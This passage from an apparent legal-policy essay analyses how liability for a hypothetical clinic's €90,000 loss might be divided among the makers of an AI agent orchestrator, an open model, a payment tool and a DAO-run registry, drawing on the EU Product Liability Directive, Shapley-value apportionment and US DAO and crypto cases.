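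The other provision prevents a manufacturer that has paid the victim from recovering from the maker of a defective software component if that maker was a small enterprise when it put the component on the market and the two had agreed to waive recovery. EU rules define a small enterprise as one with fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in turnover or assets. The waiver does not bind the victim, who can still sue the small firm directly. The provision would not help B, because B has no contract with A. But B may fall outside the Directive if it published its model as open-source software outside any commercial activity.

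### What the Directive leaves out

The Directive probably does not cover the clinic's €90,000 loss. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or the loss of data. Property and data used for professional purposes are excluded, though property that also has a private use may qualify. A company that runs a clinic is not a natural person, and a payment to the wrong party is a purely financial loss. If a doctor owned the clinic personally, the loss would still be purely financial.

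ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about firms that sell agents under their own brand, which will be liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money. The article also notes that the bank JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear losses caused by its AI agent. Excluding lost money leaves a serious gap for composed services, since many of them buy, book and pay for things. The clinic would have to rely on its contract with A or on national rules about carelessness, both of which the Directive leaves in place. If the same service had instead ordered the wrong part for an infusion pump and injured a patient, the patient could use the Directive against A and perhaps against the other contributors.

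The new rules also won't start everywhere on time. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. With less than four months to go, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and five had made no known progress.

The Bundestag has since passed Germany's new product liability law, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The vote had been scheduled for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*). *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) explains that the German rules will cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December. Sweden is likely to be slightly late. *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (Sveriges riksdag,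 2026) reports that a parliamentary committee backed a bill with a proposed start date of 1 January 2027. The bill covers purely financial loss that results from lost or corrupted data, which still would not help the clinic.

In a country that misses the deadline, a victim can't normally sue a private company under the Directive alone, but courts there must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can. Countries are not supposed to adopt stricter or looser rules, but Reed Smith found that the Finnish and Swedish proposals used less demanding language for when proof counts as excessively difficult. A victim might therefore obtain a presumption in Finland that a court elsewhere would refuse.

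Some European politicians want separate rules on AI liability to fill the gaps. The Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the case for them in an interview, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), including the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the many firms behind an AI product. The centrist parties that support the European Commission's president disagree about reviving such rules, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

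### How the owners could divide the €90,000

Joint liability gets the victim paid, but the owners still have to divide the cost. Suppose the clinic's €90,000 went out in two payments, €60,000 for equipment and €30,000 for installation, and the supplier sent a false approval for each.

A careful orchestrator from A would have asked the clinic about both payments. A careful model from B would have flagged the false approval for the equipment but missed the one for installation, because the supplier worded it more cleverly. A careful tool from C would have held only the installation payment, because only that one went to an account the clinic hadn't used before. A stricter registry from D would have stopped neither payment, so D owes nothing.

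In *How to share joint liability*, Dehez and Ferey (2013) start from what they call potential damage. For any group of owners, this is the loss that would have occurred if only they had acted as they did and careful components had replaced the rest. Writing *v* for this loss gives:

| Owners who acted as they did | Owners replaced by careful ones | Loss *v* |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | None | €90,000 |
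| A and B | C | €60,000 |
| A and C | B | €30,000 |
| Any other group | The rest | €0 |

The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, turns these figures into shares. We start with three careful owners and replace them with the real ones, one at a time, noting how much each replacement adds to the loss. These amounts depend on the order, so we repeat this for all six possible orders, and each owner's share is the average of the amounts added by their replacement.

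| Order of replacement | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | €0 | €60,000 | €30,000 |
| A, C, B | €0 | €60,000 | €30,000 |
| B, A, C | €60,000 | €0 | €30,000 |
| B, C, A | €90,000 | €0 | €0 |
| C, A, B | €30,000 | €60,000 | €0 |
| C, B, A | €90,000 | €0 | €0 |
| **Average** | **€45,000** | **€30,000** | **€15,000** |

One can check the answer by dividing each payment separately. The €60,000 equipment payment needed both A's and B's conduct, so they split it equally. The €30,000 installation payment needed both A's and C's, so they split it equally. A owes half of each payment and therefore half of the total.

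*Relative Responsibility for Cartel Damages* applies the same method, the Shapley value, to firms that fixed prices together, and explains why it is fair. A firm that made no difference to the harm pays nothing, two firms that made the same difference pay the same, and the shares add up to the full compensation. Each firm also pays the same total whether a court handles several losses together or separately. No other method meets all four conditions.

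It treats A's conduct as no worse than B's, and a court may disagree. Under the Restatement, the court divides the loss first by causation and then by responsibility. Ferey and Dehez show that this process corresponds to a weighted Shapley value. If the court thought A twice as blameworthy as either of the others, A would pay two thirds of each payment. The shares would then be €60,000 for A, €20,000 for B and €10,000 for C.

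All of this assumes that someone can work out what careful components would have done, which is much harder with real agents. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used Shapley values to help find the agent at fault in failed tasks, but its full method identified the decisive step at most 36.2% of the time.

### Why a share of the loss may not make anyone careful

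Sharing losses can weaken each owner's reason to prevent them. Suppose A, B and C agree to split every loss equally, whoever was careless. B could spend €20,000 on training its model to spot false approvals, which would reduce the losses by €30,000. Together, the three would gain €10,000. But B would pay the full €20,000 and save only €10,000, its third of the reduction, so it would lose €10,000 and would not do the training.

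The economist Bengt Holmström analysed this problem in 1982 as *moral hazard in teams*. If a team's members share the whole of a joint result, and nobody can observe what each of them did, no way of dividing it gives everyone the right incentive. For that, each would have to bear the full cost of their own carelessness, but three owners can't each bear 100% of a loss unless they together pay three times what the victim lost.

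A negligence standard solves the problem if a court can see what each owner did. Suppose the court treats a developer as careless for skipping a €20,000 precaution that would prevent €30,000 in losses, and excuses anyone who takes it. If A and C have been careful, B alone is liable for the extra €30,000, so B is better off spending the €20,000. This works only if the court knows which precautions were worth taking and B has enough money to pay. The first condition is hard to meet for a model that strangers download and use in ways B can't foresee.

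French law, as Deffains describes it, partly follows this approach when the defendants divide the compensation among themselves. Those at fault contribute according to the gravity of their fault and their part in causing the harm. If nobody was at fault, the defendants contribute according to their part in causing the harm or, failing that, in equal shares. Equal shares bring back Holmström's problem. The EU Directive leaves this division to national law, so its effect on suppliers' incentives may differ between countries.

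A negligence standard can still fail if the test of causation is too narrow. Suppose that A and C each store the clinic's bank password insecurely, and thieves steal both copies and take €90,000. Either copy would have been enough, so the loss would have happened even if one owner had been careful, and under a strict but-for test neither is liable. If protecting a copy costs €20,000 and each owner expects the other to be careless, neither has a reason to spend the money.

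Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that everyone being careful is always a stable outcome, even under the but-for test. Lando and Schweizer show that a careless outcome can also be stable in cases like the stolen passwords, where each owner's separate contribution to the harm is too small. With the Shapley value, A and C would each owe €45,000 if both were careless, so each would do better to spend €20,000 on protection. The two false approvals do not raise this difficulty, because A's care would have saved €90,000, B's €60,000 and C's €30,000.

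### When the solvent pay for the careless

The usual objection to joint liability is that it makes the owners with money pay for the carelessness of those without. If A has disappeared, the two rules lead to quite different results:

| Rule | A pays | B pays | C pays | The clinic recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | €0 | €30,000 | €15,000 | €45,000 |
| Joint and several liability | €0 | €60,000 | €30,000 | €90,000 |

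Under joint and several liability, B and C divide A's missing €45,000 in proportion to their own shares, so B pays another €30,000 and C another €15,000. The clinic did nothing wrong and B's model helped to cause the loss, which is a reason for B to pay more even if B feels that this is unfair. B also pays no more than its own care would have saved, since a careful model would have stopped the €60,000 payment, and the same is true of C. This division therefore meets Dehez and Ferey's test, under which a division is acceptable if no group of wrongdoers can object to it.

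The objection is much stronger if B has no money either. C might then have to pay the full €90,000, although a more careful tool would have prevented only €30,000 of the loss. C could fairly complain that it was paying €60,000 for a mistake it could not have prevented. A court could avoid this by first dividing the loss by causation. C would then be liable only for the €30,000 installation payment, and the clinic would bear the other €60,000. This seems fairer when the court can separate the two payments. In the original case there was only one payment, and C could have stopped all of it by asking for a signature.

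Some jurisdictions have compromised. In 1986, California's voters limited each defendant to paying its own share of non-economic losses, such as pain and suffering, but kept joint liability for economic losses. A clinic in California could therefore still claim its €90,000 from any one of the owners that a court found liable.

Insolvency also affects how careful people are, which Shavell called the *judgment-proof problem*. If B owns only €5,000, it can't lose more than that, whatever a court orders, so it has no financial reason to spend €20,000 on a precaution. Joint liability doesn't change this, but it gives owners with money a reason to avoid B or to insist that it carry insurance.

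That works well between firms that choose each other, since A can ask for proof of insurance before it uses a model. But C did not choose B and never knew that A used B's model. C could program its tool to refuse any orchestrator without insurance, but it would lose customers and still depend on A to check the model. If C can't check the model at a reasonable cost, it can do little to prevent the harm even if it is jointly liable, and it may charge more or withdraw its tool from open registries.

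## The view that those who govern the platform should answer

C can leave D's registry, but only D's token holders can change the registry's rules. With a single vote, they could have required every listed payment tool to ask for a person's signature. That rule would have saved the clinic €90,000 even if A and B had changed nothing.

On this view, people who set a platform's rules, can change its code and share its income should pay when the platform does harm. If D were a company, the clinic could sue it and collect from its assets. D's token holders have the powers of a board and may receive income as owners would, but they never registered a company. Excusing them for that reason would encourage every new platform not to register. Those who govern a platform are also better placed than any contributor to notice a dangerous pattern. C knows its own rule, but whoever runs the registry can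 find out that forty payment tools have the same one.

The people who govern a platform can be hard to identify when it is run by a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO). A DAO can have thousands of token holders, who often use pseudonyms and may never vote. Federal judges in California have faced this problem in three cases, and in two of them they turned to the general partnership, a very old form of business.

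### A partnership that nobody meant to form

Two friends who run a market stall together and split the takings are legally partners, even if they have never discussed it. In *The Legal Landscape for DAOs*, Matsumura and Hopkins quote the Californian rule that two or more persons who "carry on as co-owners a business for profit" form a *general partnership*, whether or not they intend to. They need no written agreement, office or registration. The law also presumes that anyone who receives a share of the profits is a partner, unless the money is another kind of payment, such as wages or interest on a loan.

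Shareholders normally risk only what they invested, because a registered company is a separate legal person with its own debts. Partners do business without such a company, so they take the profits and owe the debts directly. If one partner carelessly harms a customer in the course of the business, every partner is jointly and severally liable for the whole loss.

In California, a claimant must usually try to collect from the partnership's assets before claiming a partner's savings. If D were a partnership with €30,000 in its treasury and a court held it liable for the clinic's full loss, the clinic would take the €30,000 first. It could then demand the other €60,000 from any partner with money, and that partner would have to seek contributions from the others.

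### A default judgment against Ooki DAO

In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of derivatives markets, sued Ooki DAO. The DAO ran a blockchain program that let the public trade cryptocurrency with borrowed money. According to the CFTC, the law required the DAO to register and to check its customers' identities, and it had done neither. The founders had first run the program through a company and then handed control to token holders.

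The CFTC had nobody to give the court papers to, so it sent them through the help chat box on Ooki DAO's website and posted a notice on the DAO's discussion forum. The court accepted this as proper service. Nobody appeared for the DAO. Matsumura and Hopkins point out that anyone who did would have risked personal liability and had no legal incentive to do so.

In June 2023 the judge entered a *default judgment*, a ruling against a defendant who does not appear. He held that the CFTC could sue Ooki DAO as an unincorporated association, a group of people who share a purpose but have not formed a company. He did not accept that the DAO was only software, because token holders could vote to change the code, suspend trading and send money to users. He imposed a penalty of more than $630,000, banned further violations and ordered the website taken down.

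This is a weaker precedent than it looks. The judge took the CFTC's factual allegations as true, and nobody argued the other side. The claimant was a regulator enforcing market rules, and the judgment was against the DAO, not any named token holder. The CFTC had also chosen its own definition of a member, which counted only token holders who had voted.

### The theft from bZx's users

The case closest to the clinic's came out of the same project, Ooki DAO, when it was called bZx DAO. In November 2021 a thief tricked a bZx developer with a phishing message and used the developer's access to steal users' cryptocurrency. Nineteen named users, who had lost $1.7 million between them, sued defendants including the DAO, its founders and other alleged token holders, according to Leagle's *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*. They argued that the DAO had a duty to keep the money in its program secure and had not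 taken measures that would have stopped the attack.

In March 2023 a judge in the Southern District of California dismissed part of the case but let the negligence claim go ahead. Dechert's *Federal Court Holds DAO Members Can Be Treated as General Partners* explains that he applied a six-factor test and found that the users' allegations supported a duty of care. The users also alleged that token holders had a right to share in the DAO's profits. Matsumura and Hopkins write that every token holder was plausibly a partner on that basis.

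Proskauer's *DAO Deemed General Partnership in Negligence Suit over Crypto Hack* describes the ruling as apparently the first in which a court examined a DAO's status under state law in any depth. The ruling was on a *motion to dismiss*, in which a defendant asks the judge to end the case before anyone has produced evidence. The judge had to assume that the claimant's allegations were true, and he did not find that anybody had been careless or order any token holder to pay.

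If a later court applied his reasoning after a trial, someone with $200 of tokens could owe $1.7 million because a developer they had never met opened a malicious message.

### Lido DAO and its investors

Owners of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, can earn rewards by staking their coins, which means locking them up to help run the network. Lido is a service that stakes ether for them and keeps a percentage. Its governance token is LDO. DL News' *Why a16z's uproar over the Lido DAO ruling is 'overblown'* reports that Andrew Samuels bought about 130 of these tokens on an exchange in 2023 and sold them a few weeks later at a loss. He sued that December, arguing that LDO was a security that Lido should have registered with the authorities.

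Gerstein Harrow's *Amended Complaint* (2024), filed for Samuels, names "Lido DAO, a general partnership" as a defendant, along with the investment firms Andreessen Horowitz, Paradigm, Dragonfly and Robot Ventures. In June 2024 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that public posts had properly notified the DAO of the lawsuit.

Lido's token holders then had to decide whether to respond to the lawsuit. A proposal on their forum, *Appoint Entity to Respond to Pending Class Action Litigation Against Lido DAO*, warned that not responding could lead to a default judgment like the one against Ooki, after which web hosts had taken down Ooki's site. The investment firms would not defend the DAO because they were denying that they belonged to it. Under the proposal, the DAO would use its common funds to pay up to 200,000 DAI, a cryptocurrency that tracks the US dollar, to a company called Dolphin CL, which would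 hire lawyers to argue that Lido DAO was not a partnership or any other legal entity. The proposal conceded that Samuels might use the appearance itself as evidence that the DAO could be sued. Token holders approved it in July with 51.2 million tokens in favor.

Chhabria rejected the argument on 18 November 2024. He described Lido's alleged conduct as "the actions of an entity run by people", and The Defiant's *California Rules Governance Participants Are Liable for Lido DAO’s Actions* notes that he pointed to its treasury, its staff of more than 70 and its votes. The defendants also objected that a DAO's structure did not fit the rules in the partnership statutes, such as those on how people join and leave. According to JD Supra's *The “DAO Jungle” Chronicles*, Chhabria replied that these were only defaults, which partners can replace by agreement, even an unspoken one.

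The judge kept Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly in the case because Samuels had plausibly alleged that they took part in running Lido. He dismissed Robot Ventures because, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2025), Samuels had not claimed that the firm took part in governing the DAO or had ever discussed doing so.

Like the bZx decision, this was a ruling on a motion to dismiss. Chhabria left the exact shape of the partnership to a later stage, when both sides would have produced evidence, and accepted that the three firms might turn out not to be partners. The claim was also about selling unregistered securities, so even a complete victory for Samuels would not establish that a DAO owes a duty of care to people its software harms.

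The case seems to have made little progress since. The most recent coverage in Law360's *Samuels v. Lido DAO et al* (2023) dates from January 2025, when the law firm Susman Godfrey asked to become co-lead counsel for the investors. As of late 2026, there appears to be no public record of a trial, a settlement or a ruling on whether the partnership exists.

### Founders, voters, forum posters and passive holders

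Miles Jennings, general counsel of the crypto arm of Andreessen Horowitz, immediately criticized the Lido ruling, arguing that it could make anyone who participates in a DAO, even by posting in a forum, liable for what other members did. Jennings worked for a defendant, but his worry is reasonable. Many people post on such forums to ask a question or report a bug, and they do not think of themselves as going into business with strangers.

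One reply is that Chhabria relied mainly on the argument that the investors had participated "meaningfully", and dismissed Robot from the case because nobody alleged that it had participated at all (Winston & Strawn, *DAOs Watch Out*, 2024). Nathan van der Heyden of Aragon, a firm that makes software for DAOs, told DL News that the reaction was "overblown" because the ruling only let the lawsuit continue and set no precedent.

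That does not settle the objection. Some of the evidence that the firms participated was press releases and tweets in which they looked forward to being involved, and a court might find it hard to distinguish these from an enthusiastic forum post. Goldman also asks, in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, why the vote that every LDO token carries would not make every holder a partner.

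The bZx and Lido rulings in fact suggest different tests, and the choice between them matters most for people with little influence.

| Token holder | If a right to profits is enough, as in bZx | If meaningful participation is needed, as in Lido |
|---|---|---|
| Founder who still directs the project | Partner | Partner |
| Investment firm that helps to run it | Partner | Probably a partner |
| Person who votes now and then | Partner | Unclear |
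| Person with a few tokens who posts on the forum | Partner | Probably not, on the strength of a post alone |
| Person who buys tokens and does nothing | Partner | Not a partner |

The participation test is fairer because it spares people who had no real say, but it can also spare people who had power and didn't use it. Suppose one of D's token holders proposed a signature rule for payment tools, voted for it and lost, while another with ten times as many tokens didn't vote. The first could be a partner because they took part in governance, while the second might owe nothing despite having enough tokens to pass the rule. A test based on the power to change the rules would avoid this, but courts would then need to look beyond formal votes, as Bittensor, a blockchain network for AI services, suggests.

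Goldman also worries that someone who buys tokens on an exchange could take on unlimited liability for what the DAO did before the purchase. California's partnership statute removes much of that risk, because a new partner is not personally liable for debts that arose before they joined. Buyers could still be liable for what the DAO does after they join.

### What a legal wrapper protects

A DAO can avoid accidental partnership by giving itself a *legal wrapper*, a legal entity that holds its assets and makes its contracts. In 2024, Wyoming created one for DAOs, the decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association, or DUNA. It needs at least 100 members who agree to a common nonprofit purpose, and it can own property, sign contracts and appear in court in its own name. It may run a business and pay members reasonably for their work, including work on governance, but it can't distribute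 profits to them as dividends. A DAO that wants to pay dividends needs another form, such as a limited liability company.

Members of a DUNA are not liable for its debts merely because they are members. A victim can still sue the DUNA, collecting from its treasury and any insurance it has, and can also sue individuals for their own wrongdoing. D's wrapper would protect a member who had only voted on D's budget, but not a developer who had knowingly approved a fake payment tool while working for D.

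With a wrapper, the clinic would have a named defendant and would not need to prove that a partnership existed. But it would lose its claim on the members' savings, so if D had €30,000, the clinic could get no more than that from D, however rich the members were. Wealthy token holders could also spend the whole treasury on new projects every year, leaving little to claim. Wrappers therefore make it easier to sue a platform without making it more likely that the platform can pay.

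Matsumura and Hopkins recommend that DAOs use wrappers, and suggest that individual token holders also consider holding their tokens through a limited liability structure. An investment firm that did this could vote on D's rules through a company whose only asset was the tokens. The clinic might then prove that the company was a partner in D and still recover very little.

### A platform operator's duty of care

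Partnership law determines who pays for a platform's wrongs, but the clinic would first have to show that D had done something wrong. bZx's program held its users' money, so a duty to keep that money safe was fairly natural. D never held the clinic's money and only kept a list of agents, which was accurate.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, offer a way to argue that an accurate list is not enough. They want courts to treat an AI system's observable features as evidence about the people behind it. The system's goals are evidence of what those people intended, its ability to predict outcomes is evidence of what they could have foreseen, and its safeguards are evidence of how careful they were. On this view, a missing safeguard is a design choice for which somebody is responsible. The precautions they mention include human review and limits on which other agents an agent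 may create.

The same reasoning can apply to a platform. Somebody decided to let agents join D's registry and deal with each other without any check on what they would accept as an approval. That was a design choice, just as leaving the brakes off a bicycle would be, even if D's token holders never discussed it.

To judge whether such a choice was careless, Mukherjee and Chang use a formula that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A person is careless if they skip a precaution whose burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*. Suppose that checking payment tools for second-hand approvals would cost D €20,000 a year. If the yearly chance that such an approval will cost some user €90,000 is one in two, the expected loss is €45,000, and D is careless not to check. If the chance is one in ten, the expected loss is €9,000, and D may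 reasonably skip the check. The clinic would need evidence of the probability, and Mukherjee and Chang suggest looking for it in the system's records, because developers who ignore logged warnings can hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in 2026, gives some idea of how much an operator controls. Agents there swap tools, strategies and instructions that may affect systems elsewhere, and *When Agents Talk* (2026) attributes the resulting risks to the platform's structure as well as to human intent. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that agents responded faster when the site changed its "heartbeat", the interval at which they check in, and that almost every account holder controlled just one agent. The site's problems therefore came from more than 100,000 people who each did something harmless and easy, and none of them could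 have fixed the problems alone.

This is good evidence that an operator can influence agents it does not own, but much weaker evidence that a lack of moderation harms people. *Form Without Function* mostly found empty chatter on a site without working moderation. Humans also wrote some of the posts, which makes it harder to tell what the agents did on their own.

D's token holders knew that software would act on their listings within seconds, with nobody there to ask for references, which seems a good reason for some duty of care. They could object that they ran something like a telephone directory, and nobody sues the directory's publisher when a plumber floods the kitchen. But a person who finds a plumber in a directory can ask for references. The duty would be modest, because D promised only to confirm an agent's identity and C chose to read more into it.

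### What the clinic could claim from D

The clinic uses euros, so a European court might well apply different law. Germany, for example, has a civil-law partnership that needs only a shared purpose and makes its partners personally liable. If Californian law applied, the clinic would first have to show that D carried on a business for profit. This should not be hard if D charges listing fees and its token holders expect to share them. If the fees only cover the cost of running the registry, D is probably not a general partnership, and the clinic would have to treat it as an unincorporated association instead, as the CFTC did with Ooki.

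The clinic would then need to show that D owed it a duty of care. When someone has suffered a purely financial loss and has no contract with the defendant, Californian courts usually weigh six factors. Two clearly favour the clinic: its loss is certain, and a false approval on a registry full of payment tools was foreseeable. A third, the aim of preventing future harm, probably favours it too, since one rule change would protect every user. The other three are harder for the clinic, because D did not set up its registry with this clinic in mind, D's conduct was not especially blameworthy, and C's rule stood between the listing and the payment. The bZx users had a stronger case on most of these points, because they had put their own money into the DAO's program.

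If the clinic succeeded, it would still have to find a partner who could pay. The court in the earlier example put 40% of the fault on A, 40% on C and 20% on D, whose token holders were out of reach. Suppose one token holder turned out to be an investment fund that had publicly described how it helped write D's listing rules. If each party owed only its own share, the clinic could now collect D's €18,000 from the fund and would recover its whole loss. Under joint and several liability, it could demand the full €90,000 from the fund, even if A and C had disappeared.

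## The view that people who only publish models or tools should be protected

B gave its model away and could not have known that A was using it to read a clinic's messages. Under joint and several liability, B could still owe the clinic the full €90,000 if a court found B careless.

People who publish free software think this would be unjust. They give their work away, usually under a licence that offers no warranty, and other people choose to build on it. A firm that sells a service can test its components, charge for the result and buy insurance, but a volunteer can't do these things for thousands of strangers. When the EU was drafting its Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of software and connected devices, the Python Software Foundation warned that it could become liable for any product containing Python code, even though it had earned nothing from those products. Other open-source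 organizations feared a "chilling effect on open source software development", according to Wikipedia's *Cyber Resilience Act*.

Developers of blockchain protocols make a narrower argument. The DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group, holds in *Risley v. Uniswap Ruling* that a developer of neutral, decentralized software should not be liable when a third party misuses it. Hayden Adams, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Uniswap, wrote that if scammers use open-source code, "the scammers are liable, not the open source devs", as quoted in EtherWorld's *Uniswap Wins Major DeFi Lawsuit as US Court Dismisses Claims*.

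Adams's argument would not help a publisher whose own code is faulty, because in that case nobody has misused the code. The foundations want much broader protection, which would also cover liability for their own mistakes.

### The open-source exemption

The EU has largely granted this protection. Its new Product Liability Directive, the *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), does not apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity because, according to the preamble, that person has not placed a product on the market.

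The exemption requires that the source code be openly shared and that users be free to use, modify and redistribute the software. A model that anyone can download does not automatically qualify. Many developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, under a licence that forbids certain uses, and B would struggle to claim the exemption with such a licence. It is also unclear whether publishing weights without the training code and data counts as sharing the source.

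A manufacturer that builds an exempt component into a commercial product is liable for the component's defects, and the publisher is not. If A's service ordered the wrong infusion-pump part because of a misreading by B's model, the injured patient could bring a claim under the Directive against A but not B.

The patient could still try to prove under national law that B was careless, but it would be hard to show that someone who gives away a model for reading invoices owes a duty of care to a hospital patient they have never heard of.

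### When publishing becomes commercial

Under the Directive, a publisher acts commercially if it charges for its software. Asking for personal data also counts, unless the publisher uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A free product can also be commercial, for example if a company gives it away in a sponsoring campaign.

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) has a more detailed test of whether software is supplied commercially, which courts might also find useful when they apply the Directive. The supply is commercial if the publisher charges more for technical support than it actually costs, or intends to monetise the software, for instance by using it to sell other services. Accepting donations that exceed the cost of developing and providing the software can also make the supply commercial, unless the publisher doesn't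 intend to make a profit. It doesn't matter who financed the development.

| What B receives | Is B's activity commercial? |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No |
| A company's grant to train the model | Not on that ground alone |
| Donations that cover B's costs | No |
| Error reports that users choose to send | Probably not, since B does not require them |
| Users' personal data, which B requires and uses to train its next model | Yes |
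| Profitable fees for technical support | Yes, at least under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| Tokens each time somebody calls the model | Probably |

These tests do not mention crypto tokens, so the last answer depends on how the tokens work. Suppose B lists the model in D's registry instead of giving it away, and earns tokens whenever an orchestrator calls it. If the caller pays the tokens, they are a price. If D's program creates them as a reward and the caller pays nothing, B can argue that there was no price, but B still set out to earn money from the model.

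B might reply that the tokens only cover the cost of running the model. This argument is reasonable if B spends €3,000 a year on servers and receives tokens worth €2,500. If the token's price triples, B receives €7,500 for the same work, and the argument looks much weaker. A court would probably ask what B intended when it listed the model, since it would be odd if a rise in the token's price alone made a hobbyist a manufacturer.

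Payment also tends to weaken B's other arguments. To earn tokens per call, B must normally run the model on a server or have somebody run it, and must count the calls. B can then see that people are using the model and can switch it off, neither of which it could do with downloaded copies. If B is paid this way, it has much less claim to protection than the volunteer. Under the Directive, it would be strictly liable to the injured patient, but not to the clinic, whose loss was purely financial.

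### Lighter duties for open-source stewards

Most of the Cyber Resilience Act will apply from 11 December 2027, though manufacturers have had to report serious security incidents since September 2026. The Act sets security duties and leaves compensation to other laws. An open-source component falls under a manufacturer's duties only if its original maker monetises it, and people who contribute code to somebody else's open-source project have no duties under the Act.

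The Act creates a category between volunteers and manufacturers called the *open-source software steward*. A steward is a legal person that gives lasting support to particular open-source software intended for commercial use and keeps it viable. Some software foundations qualify. The European Union's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024) requires stewards to document a cybersecurity policy that encourages developers to write secure software, handle vulnerabilities properly and report them voluntarily. Authorities cannot fine a steward for breaking these rules, so they will have to rely mostly on orders and persuasion.

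B can't be a steward if B is an individual. D probably can't be one either while it has no legal form. If D's token holders adopted a legal wrapper to protect their savings, and D also supported the development of specific open-source tools, D might acquire a steward's duties, which an informal DAO would not have. Merely hosting software in an open repository does not make the host a supplier under the Act.

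### Scam tokens on Uniswap

American courts have worked out the limits of a publisher's liability case by case, and several of the most useful cases concern cryptocurrency. In *Risley v. Uniswap*, six investors had bought tokens through the Uniswap protocol, a set of blockchain programs for swapping tokens without a broker. Anyone can issue a new token there by placing it in a pool with an established one. Some issuers promoted worthless tokens and then sold their own holdings, or drained the valuable tokens from the pool. The investors could not identify these issuers, so they sued Uniswap Labs, the company behind the protocol, along with its founder, Hayden Adams, and several investment firms.

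Judge Katherine Polk Failla dismissed the investors' case against Uniswap in 2023. The investors had compared Uniswap to a company that sells defective self-driving cars, but Failla thought it was more like a carmaker whose customer uses the car to rob a bank. The Second Circuit agreed in *Nessa Risley v. Universal Navigation Inc* (2025) that it "defies logic" to hold the drafter of a program liable under the Securities Exchange Act for a third party's misuse of the platform. Its order is not binding precedent, and it sent the state-law claims back to Failla.

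She dismissed those too on 2 March 2026, with prejudice, so the investors can't file them again. Perkins Coie's *New York District Court Dismisses ‘Scam Token’ State Law Claims Against Creators* explains her reasons. A defendant aids and abets a fraud only if they actually know about it and give it substantial assistance. General warnings about scams did not show that Uniswap knew about these particular tokens, and creating a marketplace that millions of people could use lawfully was not assistance. The investors also claimed Uniswap had unjustly profited, but they did not allege it had collected any fees during the period in question. A publisher who earned tokens on every call could not rely on the absence of fees.

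A platform can still be liable if it knows of a specific fraud and acts to advance or conceal it, according to the National Law Review's *Token Fraud Decision Sets Limits on Crypto Platform Liability* (2026). The ruling also gives platforms no general protection against claims of carelessness, since none of the state claims that Failla dismissed was for ordinary negligence, the claim that the bZx users were allowed to pursue.

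*Risley* would help D more than C. D can say that it ran a lawful registry and that a dishonest supplier told the lie. But C's own rule triggered a payment based on the lie. That is more like a fault in the car than someone using the car to rob a bank, even though C's code is open to everyone.

### Tornado Cash and the programs that nobody could change

Tornado Cash is a set of blockchain programs that mixes many people's cryptocurrency so outsiders can't easily trace who paid whom. The US Treasury sanctioned it in 2022 because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. Some other users sued in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*.

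The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for them on 26 November 2024 (Levin, McDonald and colleagues, *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*). The relevant law let the Treasury block property, and the court reasoned that property must be "capable of being owned", according to the legal blog Notice & Comment. Nobody could own these programs, because nobody could alter them, remove them or keep anyone else from using them. The court explained, in a passage quoted by the writer Molly White, that more than a thousand volunteers had taken part in a procedure that permanently removed everyone's power to update the code. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. The following month, a district judge in Texas held that they had been unlawful and barred the Treasury from restoring them.

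*Van Loon* concerned what the Treasury may block, and did not establish that the people who wrote the programs are not liable for harm the programs cause. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* points out that many DAOs keep some control over their networks, and that the court's reasoning would not seem to apply to them.

Roman Storm, a developer of Tornado Cash, was prosecuted even though the programs could not be changed. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. It could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to evade sanctions, so prosecutors could seek another trial on those. In September Storm asked the judge, again Failla, to overturn the conviction. Prosecutors had argued that he did more than publish code, since he and his partners made money from a related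 token and ran the website through which many customers reached the programs. Storm's lawyers said he had no power to stop criminals from using the programs.

The case is criminal, so it doesn't settle whom the clinic should sue. But it suggests that courts will consider everything a developer does, including running a website or selling a token, and not only whether the central program is open and unchangeable.

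### Who repairs a protected publisher's component

Critics can object that protection leaves B with no duty to fix the model even after B learns that it misreads invoices, and that thousands of services might go on using it. Supporters reply that the duty passes to the firms that put the model into their products, because those firms earn money from it and are more likely to hear about the errors.

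The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act takes this approach to security flaws. A manufacturer must check the components it integrates, including free ones that are not subject to the Act. Depending on the risk, it might confirm that a component has the CE mark of conformity with EU rules, receives regular updates and has no flaws listed in public databases. It might also run further tests. If the manufacturer finds a vulnerability, it should tell whoever maintains the component and fix the problem. Where applicable, it should also share the fix, so a volunteer would receive repairs from firms without owing them any.

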